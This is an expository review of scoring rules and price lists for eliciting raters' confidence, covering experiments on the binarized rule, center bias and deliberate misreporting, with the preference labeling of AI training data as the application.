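Employers can run the lottery without calculating a winning chance for each report. In Hossain and Okui's version, a computer draws one number between 0 and 1, and the rater wins if her squared error is below that number. If she reports 80 percent and is right, her squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, so she wins 96 percent of the time. If she is wrong, the error is 0.8² = 0.64, and she wins 36 percent of the time.

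An equivalent version uses two draws and no squares. The computer draws two numbers between 0 and 100. If the rater's choice was right, she wins when her report is higher than at least one of them. If it was wrong, she wins when her report is lower than at least one of them. Suppose she reports 80 again. Each draw has a 20 percent chance of landing above 80, so both land above it 4 percent of the time, and she has a 96 percent chance of winning if she was right. Both draws land below 80 in 64 percent of cases, so she has a 36 percent chance of winning if she was wrong.

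### What the binarized rule still assumes

A rater who reports 80 percent holds a 96 percent ticket if she is right and a 36 percent ticket if she is wrong. The proof assumes that she combines these into one overall chance:

0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%.

Healy calls this subjective–objective reduction, because it combines a personal belief with the known odds of a lottery. He also proves a converse, that anyone who would report honestly under every rescaled version of the rule must be combining the chances in this way.

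Raters may still not report their true confidence. A rater who dislikes betting on her own uncertain judgment might prefer to report 50 percent, which gives her a 75 percent chance of the prize whether she is right or wrong. Another might see from the table that reporting 70 percent instead of 80 lowers her chance by five points if she is right and raises it by fifteen if she is wrong. That looks better only if she forgets that she expects to be right four times as often as wrong. Later experiments in Pittsburgh found that people who saw how their reports changed their chances tended to shift their reports toward the center.

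The rule depends less on how people weigh their overall chance of winning. Hossain and Okui show that it works for someone who treats an 84 percent chance as if it were 75 percent, as long as she always prefers a higher chance to a lower one. Under prospect theory, a well-known theory of such distortions, their proof also requires that losing the lottery doesn't feel like a gain, so they advise against a consolation prize.

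A rater's other stakes in being right can still distort her report. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that the binarized rule implicitly assumes a person's preferences don't depend on which outcome occurs. Here, that means the $8 prize must be worth as much to the rater when she is right as when she is wrong. A separate bonus for correct choices breaks this assumption. If she has square-root utility, no other wealth and an $8 bonus for being right, the prize is worth less than half as much to her when she gets the bonus as when she doesn't. Her best report then falls from her true confidence of 80 percent to 62 percent.

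Armantier and Treich note that the rule still works in theory if every payment is made in lottery tickets. The employer would have to pay the bonus as an additional chance of winning the same $8.

### The first tests

Hossain and Okui compared the two rules with 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each student saw how many balls of each color were in an urn of 100 and reported the chance of drawing, or not drawing, a particular color. The students first made ten practice predictions and learned after each one what they would have earned under both rules. Then they made two predictions for money, one under each rule. An honest report had the same average payoff under both.

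The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, was 10.3 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13.0 under the ordinary quadratic rule. The difference of about 2.7 points was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Hossain and Okui describe the binarized reports as 8 points closer to the truth, but that figure is the square root of the difference between the two average squared errors, rather than the difference between the typical errors.

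The gain also appeared mainly at low probabilities. The researchers' fitted lines suggest that a student who knew the chance was 20 percent typically reported about 25 percent under the quadratic rule and 21 percent under the binarized rule. At 80 percent, the typical report was about 76 percent under both rules. Confidence ratings for a chosen answer are mostly above 50 percent, where this experiment gives little sign of an improvement. The researchers also rejected the hypothesis that reports under the binarized rule were fully accurate on average.

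The students' attitudes to risk provide a better argument for the binarized rule. Hossain and Okui asked each student to put a cash value on five lotteries and counted how often that value was no higher than the lottery's average payoff. Under the quadratic rule, students with higher counts gave reports that responded less to the true probability, as the theory predicts. Hossain and Okui detected no such relationship under the binarized rule.

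A second experiment, with 62 students in Hong Kong, compared the two rules on a task where risk aversion should not distort reports. Students predicted a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts, and even a risk-averse student would do best to report the average she expected. The ordinary rule should therefore already work, and the two rules performed equally well. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, also found evidence in favor of lottery payments for reports of belief.

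Lottery payments in general have a much worse record. In 1999 the economists Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink tested whether such payments make people behave as if they were risk neutral and, as Hossain and Okui recount, the payments did much worse than money. Healy calls the experimental evidence on combining chances "pretty negative" but treats scoring rules as an exception, citing Hossain and Okui. The students in Hossain and Okui's experiment had ten rounds of practice with feedback, which may have helped. A rater who has only read a page of instructions might not do as well.

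### The price list

A price list finds the same belief without asking anyone to combine two lotteries. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it as a hundred simple questions. Each row offers a bet on the event or a lottery with known odds. For a rater who is 80 percent sure of her choice, some of the rows would look like this:

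| Row | Option A | Option B | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 if my choice is right | $8 with a 1% chance | A |
| 50 | $8 if my choice is right | $8 with a 50% chance | A |
| 79 | $8 if my choice is right | $8 with a 79% chance | A |
| 80 | $8 if my choice is right | $8 with an 80% chance | Either |
| 81 | $8 if my choice is right | $8 with an 81% chance | B |
| 100 | $8 if my choice is right | $8 with a 100% chance | B |

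The employer picks one row at random and gives her the option she preferred in that row. She can name the row where she would switch from A to B instead of answering all hundred questions, and the employer fills in her answers from that.

Suppose she says 70 instead of 80. If the employer picks row 75, she gets a lottery with a 75 percent chance when she could have had a bet that she thinks has an 80 percent chance. If she says 90 and the employer picks row 85, she gets her 80 percent bet instead of an 85 percent lottery. In the rows where the lie doesn't change whether she gets the bet or the lottery, it makes no difference, so lying can lower her chance of winning, as she sees it, but never raise it.

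She can see this by looking at one row at a time. Whether or not she is risk averse, the argument requires only that she never prefer a payment that is worse in some rows and better in none, a condition called monotonicity or statewise dominance. Healy states a theorem that anyone who combines chances as the binarized rule requires also satisfies statewise dominance, which is enough to make the price list work however the employer weights the rows. The price list therefore works for everyone for whom every version of the binarized rule works, and possibly for others.

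*Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* extends this to other information about beliefs. It finds that, under broad conditions, lists need either the same assumptions as scoring rules or weaker ones. It also finds that, for several known lists, no method can obtain the same information under weaker assumptions.

Healy warns that if people merge the random choice of row with the lotteries inside the rows, the weaker assumption, monotonicity, holds only for those who follow expected utility theory. Researchers who doubt expected utility but believe people merge lotteries therefore shouldn't trust the list. A similar problem arises with people who dislike unknown odds.

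The evidence on presentation is mixed too. Healy and Alexander Brown found that people didn't answer truthfully when the whole list was on one screen, but did when each row had its own screen and the rows came in random order. It would be impractical to ask a rater a hundred separate questions about every comparison. Healy still recommends the single list, partly because of an experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith in which people reported how likely an event was after seeing new evidence. Their reports were closest to the mathematically correct answer with the list and furthest from it with the binarized rule. Accuracy in that experiment depended on both honesty and skill at updating beliefs, so we can't tell which of the two the list improved.

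### Weaker incentives, and a third option

A price list with evenly weighted rows also provides only half the incentive. If the rater answers honestly, she keeps her 80 percent bet in about 80 percent of the rows and gets a lottery averaging 90 percent in the rest, so her overall chance is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 90% = 82%.

If she says 70, her chance of winning is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 85% = 81.5%. She loses half a percentage point, compared with a full point under the binarized rule. The employer could make up for the smaller loss by doubling the value of the prize.

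In preference labeling, unlike with dice, the rater also chooses which answer to bet on, and this gives the price list an advantage. Under the binarized rule, a rater who thinks A is right with 80 percent probability can choose A and report 80, or choose B and report 20. Both give her an 84 percent chance of the prize, so if the employer pays only for confidence, she has no financial reason to choose the answer she thinks is right. A scale that starts at 50 percent avoids this, because choosing B would then give her at most a 75 percent chance. Under the price list, she has an 82 percent chance if she chooses A and only a 52 percent chance if she chooses B.

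*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* studies this kind of situation, in which a person takes an action and then reports, for example, how likely that action is to be the best one. Its payment schemes combine a reward for the action with a reward for the report. The price list does the same implicitly, since Healy's formula for it is an even mixture of the binarized rule and a plain payment of $8 if the event happens.

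Healy and the economist Greg Leo have developed a list with three options in each row. The rater can bet that her choice is right, bet that it is wrong, or take the lottery with known odds. One of the two bets always has at least a 50 percent chance of winning, so the lotteries only need to run from 50 to 100 percent. A rater who is 80 percent sure takes the first bet in the rows from 50 to 80, which make up 60 percent of the list, and the lottery in the rest. Her overall chance is

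0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 90% = 84%.

If she reports 70, her chance is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 85% = 83%. These are the same chances as under the binarized rule, so the third option restores the full incentive. She still only has to compare the options within each row. But because she can now bet against her own choice, she again does equally well by choosing B and reporting 20 percent. An employer who uses the three-option list would also need to pay for correct choices, preferably in chances of the same prize.

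## What people report when they see how the binarized rule pays

Under the binarized rule, people have the best chance of winning the prize if they report honestly. But *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that university students in Pittsburgh misreported far more often when they could see their chances of winning than when the experimenters only told them that honesty paid best.

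### The urn experiment

To know what an honest report would be, the researchers told participants the probability in advance. Economists call this an induced probability. Each round began with two urns of five balls each, a red urn with more red balls and a blue urn with fewer. Participants were told the chance that a random draw would pick the red urn, such as 8 in 10, and then used a slider to report how likely it was that the red urn had been picked. Someone told "8 in 10" only had to enter 80 percent to report honestly.

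Each session had ten rounds with three guesses per round. Participants guessed once before seeing any balls from the chosen urn, again after seeing one, and again after seeing two. The researchers paid for one guess in each of two rounds, with an $8 prize each time.

Five groups of about 60 students did this task. They all read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The groups differed only in what else they learned about the payment.

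- The full-information group read a verbal description of the rule and saw their chances of winning change as they moved the slider. At 30 percent, the screen showed a 51 percent chance of winning if the urn was red and 91 percent if it was blue. After each round, they also saw the chances their guesses had earned.
- The calculator group had all of this, plus a tool that combined the two chances. They could enter a belief and see the overall chance of winning for each possible report.
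- The description group read the verbal description, based on two random draws, but never saw any chances of winning.
- The feedback group saw no description and no chances beside the slider. After each round, they learned what chances their guesses had earned.
- The no-information group had only the assurance about honesty. They could ask for the payment details at the end, and one of the 60 did.

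### More numbers, more false reports

Danz and colleagues counted a first guess as false if it differed at all from the stated probability. The table shows how often first guesses were false when the stated probability was 20, 30, 70 or 80 percent, and in which direction they differed.

| Group | False reports | Toward 50% | Toward the nearer end (0 or 100%) | Past 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
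| Full information and calculator | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| Verbal description | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 3.9% |
| No information | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% | 3.6% |

In the full-information group, 85 percent of participants made at least one false report in ten rounds, compared with half of the no-information group. The rate of false reports stayed about the same throughout the session, so practice didn't help. Few of these reports can have been slips with the slider, because the average one was off by 17 points, and the full-information group's rate was still 40.6 percent when the researchers ignored errors of up to five points.

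Most of the difference between the groups comes from reports that moved toward 50 percent, which were almost five times as common with full information as with none. Reports that moved toward the nearer end of the scale increased much less, and that increase could be due to chance. Seeing the payment numbers therefore seems to have caused a pull to the center, the tendency to report probabilities closer to 50 percent than the true or believed value.

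When the stated probability was 50 percent, participants could not move their reports closer to the center, and roughly a fifth to a quarter of reports were false in every group. The no-information group made false reports at about this rate whatever the probability. Some students evidently misread the task or preferred their own hunch to the stated probability, regardless of how the experimenters paid them.

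Danz and colleagues point out that a cautious report can tempt someone who is 99 percent sure even more than someone who is 80 percent sure. If the person who is 99 percent sure reports 89 percent instead, her chance of winning when she is wrong rises from 2 to 21 percent, while her chance when she is right falls only from 99.99 to 98.79 percent. Her overall chance still falls by one percentage point, because she is almost never wrong. If raters react to the numbers as these students did, their ratings on the easiest comparisons could be especially prone to understated confidence.

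### What participants learned from feedback

The feedback group started out like the no-information group. Across all stated probabilities, 21.7 percent of their first guesses were false in the first two rounds, and 34.2 percent were false in the last two. For probabilities other than 50 percent, the rate rose from 20.0 to 40.6 percent. Differences between groups can't explain the change, because the same people became less accurate as they learned more about the payment.

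Danz and colleagues describe this as growing center bias, but the evidence here points to more false reports, not a stronger pull to the center. In their breakdown of the last two rounds, 8.7 percent of reports for probabilities other than 50 percent moved toward the center and 27.5 percent moved toward the nearer end. The percentages imply only about 70 reports, so the exact split is uncertain.

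The type of feedback might explain the difference. A student who reported 80 percent and then learned that the urn was red saw that she had earned a 96 percent chance of winning. She could easily conclude that a higher report would have given her a better chance, which was true for that round. She never saw what chance the same report would have earned if the urn had been blue, whereas the full-information group saw both chances.

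An employer who leaves the payment numbers out of the instructions may therefore only delay the problem. If raters see what they earned on each known-answer item, they can work out how the rule pays, as the feedback group did within a few rounds. This is an inference from an experiment with students and urns, but professional raters would have many more rounds to learn.

### Where the errors came from

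Danz and colleagues used the differences between groups to estimate how much each cause contributed to the 52.8 percent rate.

1. The no-information group made false reports 20.3 percent of the time without seeing any payment numbers. That is 38 percent of the full-information rate, and the researchers attribute it to the task itself.
2. The calculator lowered the rate by 13.0 points, from 52.8 to 39.8 percent. They attribute this 25 percent to failure to combine the two lotteries into one overall chance.
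3. The remaining 19.5 points, or 37 percent, come from some other feature of the incentives, such as a wish to have a decent chance of winning whichever urn came up.

This split is rough because it assumes the calculator completely solved the problem of combining lotteries, but the calculator seems to have helped some people more than others. Among participants who had the calculator, those who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made fewer false reports. This pattern didn't appear in the full-information or no-information groups. Some of the last 37 percent may therefore also come from failure to combine the lotteries. The calculator's effect is also uncertain, since it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

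Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause. After the urn rounds, participants chose between sure payments and lotteries, which measured their attitudes to risk. Those attitudes predicted neither how often people made false reports nor how far they leaned toward the center. In that respect the binarized rule worked as intended. But economists had long taken the pull toward the center under the quadratic rule as a sign of risk aversion, and this experiment produced the same pull with no detectable link to risk attitudes.

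In the exit survey, one participant said they were risk averse and explained that reporting 50 percent guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize. Others may have been less aware of what they were doing. In the full-information group, 70 percent agreed that they had always reported their most accurate guess, but only 15 percent had entered the stated probability every time.

### When participants had to form their own belief

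A rater comparing two answers isn't given a probability she can copy. The second and third guesses are closer to her situation, because participants had to work out for themselves how much a red or blue ball should change their estimate. The researchers could calculate the correct probability, but even an honest participant might get it wrong. Excluding cases in which the balls made the answer certain, only 6.9 percent of these guesses were exactly correct.

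Danz and colleagues therefore looked for reports more than 15 points from the correct answer. When the correct answer was moderately far from 50 percent (between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85), 41 percent of reports in the full-information group were this far off, compared with 32 percent in the no-information group. Many of these reports may have been honest mistakes, but both groups faced the same problems, so the payment information probably explains the nine-percentage-point difference.

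A clearer sign is that 11.6 percent of answers in those cases were exactly 50 percent when people had full information, compared with 2.9 percent when they had none. The overall distortion was smaller than for the first guesses, but having to think about the answer did not remove it. A developer who sees many ratings of 50 percent therefore can't assume that the comparisons were close.

### The same payments without a question about beliefs

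The urn experiment leaves open whether people disliked the honest option or had trouble connecting it to the question. To find out, Danz and colleagues removed the question and asked 162 people, who had just finished an unrelated experiment, to choose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue one, and participants knew the probability that the red ticket would count.

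The pairs offered the same chances of winning $8 as the binarized rule. These are four of them, with the overall chance when the red ticket has a 20 percent chance of counting:

| Report that would earn this pair | Red ticket wins | Blue ticket wins | Overall chance of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 20% | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 30% | 51% | 91% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The second pair is best, but most people chose another. About 51 percent picked a pair shifted toward equal chances and 20 percent picked one shifted toward the nearer extreme, so at most 30 percent chose the best pair. When the red ticket had a 30 percent chance of counting, those figures were 38 and 19 percent, so at most 43 percent chose the best pair.

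These participants had no assurance about which choice would give them the best chance, which may be why they did worse than the urn groups. Still, the slider and confusion about probabilities probably don't fully explain the false reports, because many people prefer the more even pair, or at least think it is better, even when nobody has asked them to report anything.

### The quadratic rule

Danz and colleagues also tested the ordinary quadratic rule with two online groups of 60 participants. For stated probabilities other than 50 percent, 39.2 percent of reports were false when participants saw the payment numbers and 25.6 percent when they did not.

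Measured risk attitudes again did not predict who made false reports. The researchers say they can't rule out risk aversion as an explanation for the difference here, and a few choices between lotteries may be too crude a measure to detect it.

The rate with numbers was lower than the 52.8 percent under the binarized rule, but the quadratic test took place online and the binarized one in a laboratory. The difference therefore doesn't show that the older quadratic rule works better, and comparisons within each test are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

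### How the distortion changed a research finding

Researchers usually elicit beliefs to explain something else, and the pull to the center can change their conclusions. Danz and colleagues showed this by repeating a 2007 study of gender and competition by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, who is also a coauthor of the 2022 paper. The original study found that men were more likely than women to enter a tournament, partly because they were more confident of winning.

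In the repeat, students had two minutes per round to add as many pairs of two-digit numbers as they could. In the first round, they earned 50 cents per correct answer. In the second, they competed in groups of four, and only the winner earned money, at $2 per correct answer. For the third, they chose between the two schemes. Finally, they reported how likely they were to have ranked first, second, third and fourth in the tournament, and the binarized rule used their reports to set their chances of winning a $4 prize. Some students saw how each possible report would affect those chances, while the others read only that accurate reports gave them the best chance.

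The researchers analyzed 142 students, 74 without the payment numbers and 68 with them. The gaps below take differences in performance into account.

| Gap between men and women | Without payment numbers | With payment numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of ranking first | 15 points | 4 points (not significant) |
| Choosing the tournament | 26 points | 36 points |
| Choosing the tournament, adjusted for confidence | 15 points | 38 points |

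Among participants who didn't see the payoff numbers, the results matched the original study. Men were more confident than women, and controlling for confidence shrank the gender gap in tournament entry. A researcher with only the reports of participants who saw the numbers would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident and that confidence explained none of the gap.

This is probably because men's beliefs were further from an even split among the four ranks, so their reports had further to move. In the urn experiment, reports also moved more toward the center when the probabilities were more extreme. The researchers estimate that reports moved 29 percent of the way to the center for stated probabilities of 20 and 80 percent, and 15 percent of the way for 30 and 70 percent.

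The 11-point difference between the estimates of 15 and 4 points could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 8 points. A later study of 263 students makes the larger gap more believable. It used the 2007 method, which paid people for guessing their rank correctly, and women were 25 percentage points less likely than men to say they had come first. Adjusting for those guesses reduced the gap in tournament entry from 28 to 19 points.

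The same thing could happen with preference data. Suppose a developer wants to know whether medical raters are more confident than general raters on health questions. If seeing the payment numbers moves the more confident group's reports further toward 50 percent, the two groups will look more alike than they are. The developer might not be able to correct this afterwards, since Danz and colleagues tried to recover the missing gender gap from the distorted reports and failed.

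### Two tests of whether an incentive works

A rule is incentive compatible if honesty is the best policy for the people its designers have in mind. Danz and colleagues argue that a rule should also be behaviorally incentive compatible, meaning that real people respond to it as intended. They propose two minimum requirements:

1. People report more honestly when they know what the incentives are.
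2. When people choose directly among the payments, most of them pick the one that theory says is best.

The binarized rule failed both tests. The quadratic rule failed the first, and the researchers did not run the second on it.

Both tests are easy to pass. A rule could pass the first if information about the payments lowered false reports from 50 percent to 45, which would still leave a developer with poor data. The second requires only a majority, so a rule that 40 percent of people misunderstand could pass. An employer could run the first test before a labeling project by giving raters a few urn questions and showing the payment numbers to a random half.

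Danz and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the numbers, the obvious response to a failed test, gives more accurate data, but they call it "somewhat perverse" and are uneasy about asking people to respond to incentives they can't see. The students in the no-information group didn't know what the lotteries were, so they couldn't have been comparing them. They were accurate either because they believed the assurance or because copying the stated number was easiest. Neither reason guarantees that a rater will make the effort to judge how sure she is about a difficult comparison.

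The verbal description is a compromise that tells participants how a computer decides whether they win. Someone good at mathematics could work out all the chances from it. The overall false-report rate in that group, including stated probabilities of 50 percent, was 24.5 percent, statistically indistinguishable from 21.7 percent in the no-information group. But Danz and colleagues doubt that many participants understood the incentives from the description. If they are right, the description avoids the distortion largely because participants still don't know the incentives, as in the no-information group.

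Most of the earlier studies that Danz and colleagues reviewed gave participants at least some payment numbers. Many included two or more worked examples, which make the trade-off between the two lotteries easy to see.

### Later reviews and replications

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review this kind of evidence more broadly for economists. They distinguish indirect tests, which examine how people behave when a rule is in use, from direct tests, which examine how people respond to its incentives. They conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports.

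The review doesn't provide a new experiment to support that conclusion. In its data files, Danz and colleagues list four earlier papers as the sources for its figures: their own 2022 paper, Hossain and Okui's original test of the binarized rule, a 2009 study of how to correct reports for risk attitudes, and a 2020 replication that compared the quadratic and binarized rules. The review therefore draws on more than one laboratory, but it doesn't independently confirm the Pittsburgh results.

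Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the 2022 paper's data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, released by the Institute for Replication, which organizes checks of published research. They confirmed the pull to the center, and it held up under further checks. Their results make an error in the original analysis less likely, but they can't show whether other people would behave the same way because the data came from the original study.

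Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, tried to answer that question with new participants. He planned to recruit 140 people at a conference and have them predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, with or without information about the payment. Only eight took part, far too few to support or contradict the original finding.

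## Whether misunderstanding, screen design or deliberate shading explains the errors

Students in Pittsburgh misreported more often when they saw how the binarized rule pays, but that result alone doesn't show why. They may have shaded their reports on purpose, accepting a lower overall chance of the prize in return for a better chance if they turned out to be wrong. They may have misunderstood the question or the payment rule. Or the numbers on the screen may have distracted them from an answer they would otherwise have copied correctly. The cause matters to an employer because a clearer explanation could help a confused rater but would do little to stop one who shades on purpose.

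### What each explanation predicts

A person who shades on purpose knows her belief and reports something else, usually a number closer to 50. Every proper rule gives her some temptation to do this. Let s1(q) be her chance of the prize if she reports q and is right, and s0(q) her chance if she is wrong. If she believes p, an honest report can be her best one only if a small change in it gains her nothing overall:

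p · s1′(p) + (1 − p) · s0′(p) = 0, so −s0′(p) / s1′(p) = p / (1 − p).

At 80 percent, the right side equals 4, so if she lowers her report slightly, her chance of winning rises four times as fast in the bad case as it falls in the good one. Danz and colleagues thought this imbalance might draw people toward the center. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, reply that any rule that rewards honesty must have this imbalance, so a better formula can't remove the temptation.

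Confused people should make errors in both directions, especially on difficult questions or if they are bad with numbers. Distracted people should do better when the experimenter moves the payment numbers off the answer screen, even if they read the same details beforehand.

All three explanations predict fewer errors when the experimenter hides the numbers entirely, so the main Pittsburgh comparison can't separate them. In another part of that study, Danz and colleagues had people choose directly among pairs of lottery tickets, with no belief to report. Most still missed the best pair, which suggests that distraction doesn't explain all the errors.

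### What pairs of students said to each other

Healy and Kagel looked for deliberate misreporting by having people discuss their answers. They recruited Ohio State University students over Zoom and put them in teams of two. Partners agreed on a number by chat, and the researchers searched the messages for signs that a team planned to report something other than what it believed. The students also answered questions alone, some before the team round and some after it, and the order made no difference.

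The binarized rule applied to 122 students, a price list to another 122, and the remaining 63 saw no payment details. Everyone received $12 and could win another $8. The two easiest questions asked for the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar of 20 marbles, 12 of them red, and the chance that a coin would land heads. Among students working alone, 3 to 8 percent got the jar question wrong, depending on the group, and 6 to 15 percent got the coin question wrong, with the highest rate under the binarized rule.

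The table shows how often teams gave a wrong answer to the seven questions that had a correct one.

| Question | Binarized rule | Price list | No payment details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar with 60% red marbles | 0.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Coin flip | 6.9% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Median of a three-slice spinner | 13.8% | 25.4% | 7.4% |
| Mean of a three-slice spinner | 45.7% | 28.2% | 17.9% |
| Median of a six-slice spinner | 32.8% | 58.6% | 47.2% |
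| Which jar, after seeing one marble | 59.5% | 54.1% | 73.1% |
| Which jar, after seeing two marbles | 94.7% | 93.5% | 100% |

The difficulty of the question mattered far more than the payment rule. In an earlier version of the slides, with fewer participants, Healy and Kagel concluded that hiding the payment details worked best on easy questions and worst on hard ones. They suggested that the details distract people from an easy problem but may help them concentrate on a difficult one.

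The larger sample supports this only in part. Teams without payment details did worst on the last two questions, but they came second on the six-slice spinner. There were only 31 such teams, so the gap between 73 and 60 percent has a standard error of about 10 points and could be due to chance.

Many errors on the last two questions were probably ordinary reasoning mistakes. Healy lists several in the course notes, including the belief that a drawn marble gives no evidence about which jar it came from. Someone who starts at 50 percent and believes this will still honestly report 50 percent after the draw, which looks just like deliberate shading.

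### How often teams planned to misreport

Two people independently coded the chats, marking teams that experimented with the payment calculator and teams that reported something other than their stated belief. In the talk slides, Healy and Kagel report that 8 of 61 teams under the binarized rule departed from a stated belief at least once, compared with 3 of 61 with the price list and none of the 31 without payment details.

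Those eight teams made eight such reports out of 671 (61 teams with 11 questions each). Only one was on an easy question. Playing with the calculator was more common. Sixteen teams did it under the binarized rule, mostly on questions they found hard. Healy and Kagel conclude that people turn to the calculator when they have no idea what to answer.

Healy's course notes, updated in March 2026, give lower counts. Ten teams tried out the calculator under the binarized rule, and only one departed from its stated belief. The counts in the slides are probably more recent, because the slides report a full sample for a later part of the project whose results the notes still describe as preliminary. Deliberate misreporting is rare in both versions.

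The few teams that adjusted their answers didn't always move toward 50 percent. One team thought students at a prestigious school were 90 percent likely to know the capital of Australia. The partners tried higher numbers, saw a chance of winning rise and entered 100. They had apparently looked only at their chance of winning if they were right, which always rises with the number entered.

Another team noticed that numbers closer to 50 made the two chances more equal. A cautious person would want that insurance, but the partners decided to "go for a big one" and entered 85. On the coin question, one student insisted that heads was always more likely and wanted 60 percent. When the partner called this false, the student offered 55 as a compromise, and the partner accepted while pointing out that 55 was also wrong.

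The chats could miss some deliberate shading. One pair entered 75 percent for the coin without exchanging any messages, and a student might be embarrassed to suggest to a partner they don't know that they both lie. Partners also often corrected each other's mistakes. A rater usually works alone, so the team results may overstate how accurate and honest she would be.

### A rule that rewards lying

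Healy and Kagel also tested whether people would misreport when doing so improved their chance of winning, and whether they would talk about it. They gave 60 more students the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration, and offered chances of winning the same prize. For the jar with 60 percent red marbles, a report of 100 has a 60 percent chance of winning, compared with 52 percent for the honest report. The students had the same kind of screen as under the binarized rule, and the researchers didn't tell them which report was best.

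Nearly 90 percent of the students working alone still entered 60 for the jar, and only two entered 100. Every team entered 60. On at least one question, 4 of 30 teams departed from a belief they had stated in the chats, about the same share as under the binarized rule. In one pair, a student pointed out that entering 100 would raise their chance from 52 to 60 percent, and the partner agreed.

Healy and Kagel infer that people are not very sensitive to incentives and seem to dislike lying. This makes deliberate shading less likely as a general explanation, but it weakens the case for carefully designed payment rules. If people answer honestly even when lying would earn them more, their honesty under the binarized rule or the price list doesn't show that the rule keeps them honest.

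Raters might learn to shade their reports with experience. Healy's notes summarize a 1989 experiment by the economists Nelson and Bessler, in which reports under a proper rule and a linear rule were the same in the early rounds but differed later. A rater who labels thousands of items would have much longer than the Ohio students to discover which reports pay best.

### Why the Ohio and Pittsburgh results differ

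The false-report rate of 52.8 percent that Danz and colleagues found with full information is not directly comparable with the low error rates in Ohio, because the two figures come from different probabilities. The easy probability questions in Ohio had correct answers of 50 and 60 percent. Participants could not shade a 50 toward the center, and they could shade a 60 by only 10 points. The 52.8 percent figure, from Pittsburgh, covers stated probabilities of 20, 30, 70 and 80 percent, which participants could shade by 20 or 30 points.

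The most direct comparison between the two experiments is at 50 percent, where about a fifth to a quarter of Pittsburgh reports were false, compared with 6 to 15 percent for Ohio students working alone. The payment numbers can't explain that gap, because the Pittsburgh rate at 50 percent was similar with and without them.

Healy and Kagel also used a milder version of the binarized rule, to match the average payment from the price list. In effect, half of a person's chance of winning came from the rule and half was fixed. If the fixed half is based on a belief of 80 percent, someone who honestly reports 80 has an 88 percent chance of winning if she is right and 58 percent if she is wrong, compared with 96 and 36 under the usual rule. She has less to insure against, and the numbers on her screen look less alarming.

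The screens also differed. Pittsburgh participants clicked on a slider, while the Ohio students typed a number. Healy and Kagel suspect that the slider led to inexact answers, and that the stated probability, which changed from screen to screen, was displayed too small to notice easily. Inexact clicking can't explain the main Pittsburgh result, because all five groups there used the slider and the average false report with full information was off by 17 points. More plausibly, people overlooked the stated probability while watching the payment numbers move.

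In an online follow-up, Healy and Kagel divided 502 US adults from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, into five groups of about 100. Two groups saw the payment details on the screen where they answered, one with the binarized rule and one with the price list. Two others read the details only in the instructions, and the fifth received no payment details.

Healy and Kagel conclude that the Pittsburgh results are sensitive to the interface. They ask people not to call their study a failed replication, since they also changed the participants, the illustrations, the wording of the instructions, the calculator and the size of the incentives. The comparison with Pittsburgh therefore can't show which of these changes mattered.

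The comparison among their own five groups is cleaner. Healy reports that 86 percent of people who saw the binarized rule's details while answering passed a three-question comprehension test, compared with 95 percent of those who read them only in the instructions. The corresponding figures for the price list were 92 and 90 percent, and 98 percent of people given no payment details passed. The differences across the five groups are statistically significant and suggest that distraction and misunderstanding may be hard to separate, at least for the binarized rule, because a crowded screen could contribute to both.

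In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy now advises researchers to have people type a number and to explain the payment in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window. The toolbox opens with a warning that science supports some of its advice better than the rest.

### Online workers and number skill

University students are used to tests and arithmetic. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) instead studied 470 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. These workers are closer to paid raters than students are. They earned an average of about $11 an hour, only 8 percent were of college age, and 15 percent had no education beyond high school.

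One group received a flat 20 cents for each part of the task, whatever they reported. Another was paid under the binarized rule, with a 40-cent prize. The third was paid under a random-draw version of the price list, in which workers reported only a probability and never saw the list, and the computer drew the row that counted.

All three groups used the same slider. The researchers explained how each payment worked and told the two groups with prizes that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning, but tried to limit the numerical detail. The first five questions were about events such as a die roll, so each report had a correct probability to compare it with.

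| | Flat fee | Random-draw price list | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that were exactly correct | 59.5% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Average error | 11.3 points | 12.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Payment quiz answers correct on first try | 72% | 47% | 73% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The quiz suggests that workers found the random-draw method hardest, although each group answered different questions. The workers also rated its instructions the most difficult.

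Number skills made a much bigger difference. Before learning how they would be paid, workers answered six basic probability questions, such as the chance of rolling an even number. They got 3.1 right on average, and 18 percent got none right. In Burdea and Woon's statistical model, an attentive college graduate with good number skills gives the exact probability 87 percent of the time when paid a flat fee. Poor number skills lower that by 43 percentage points, and failing an attention check lowers it by 14.

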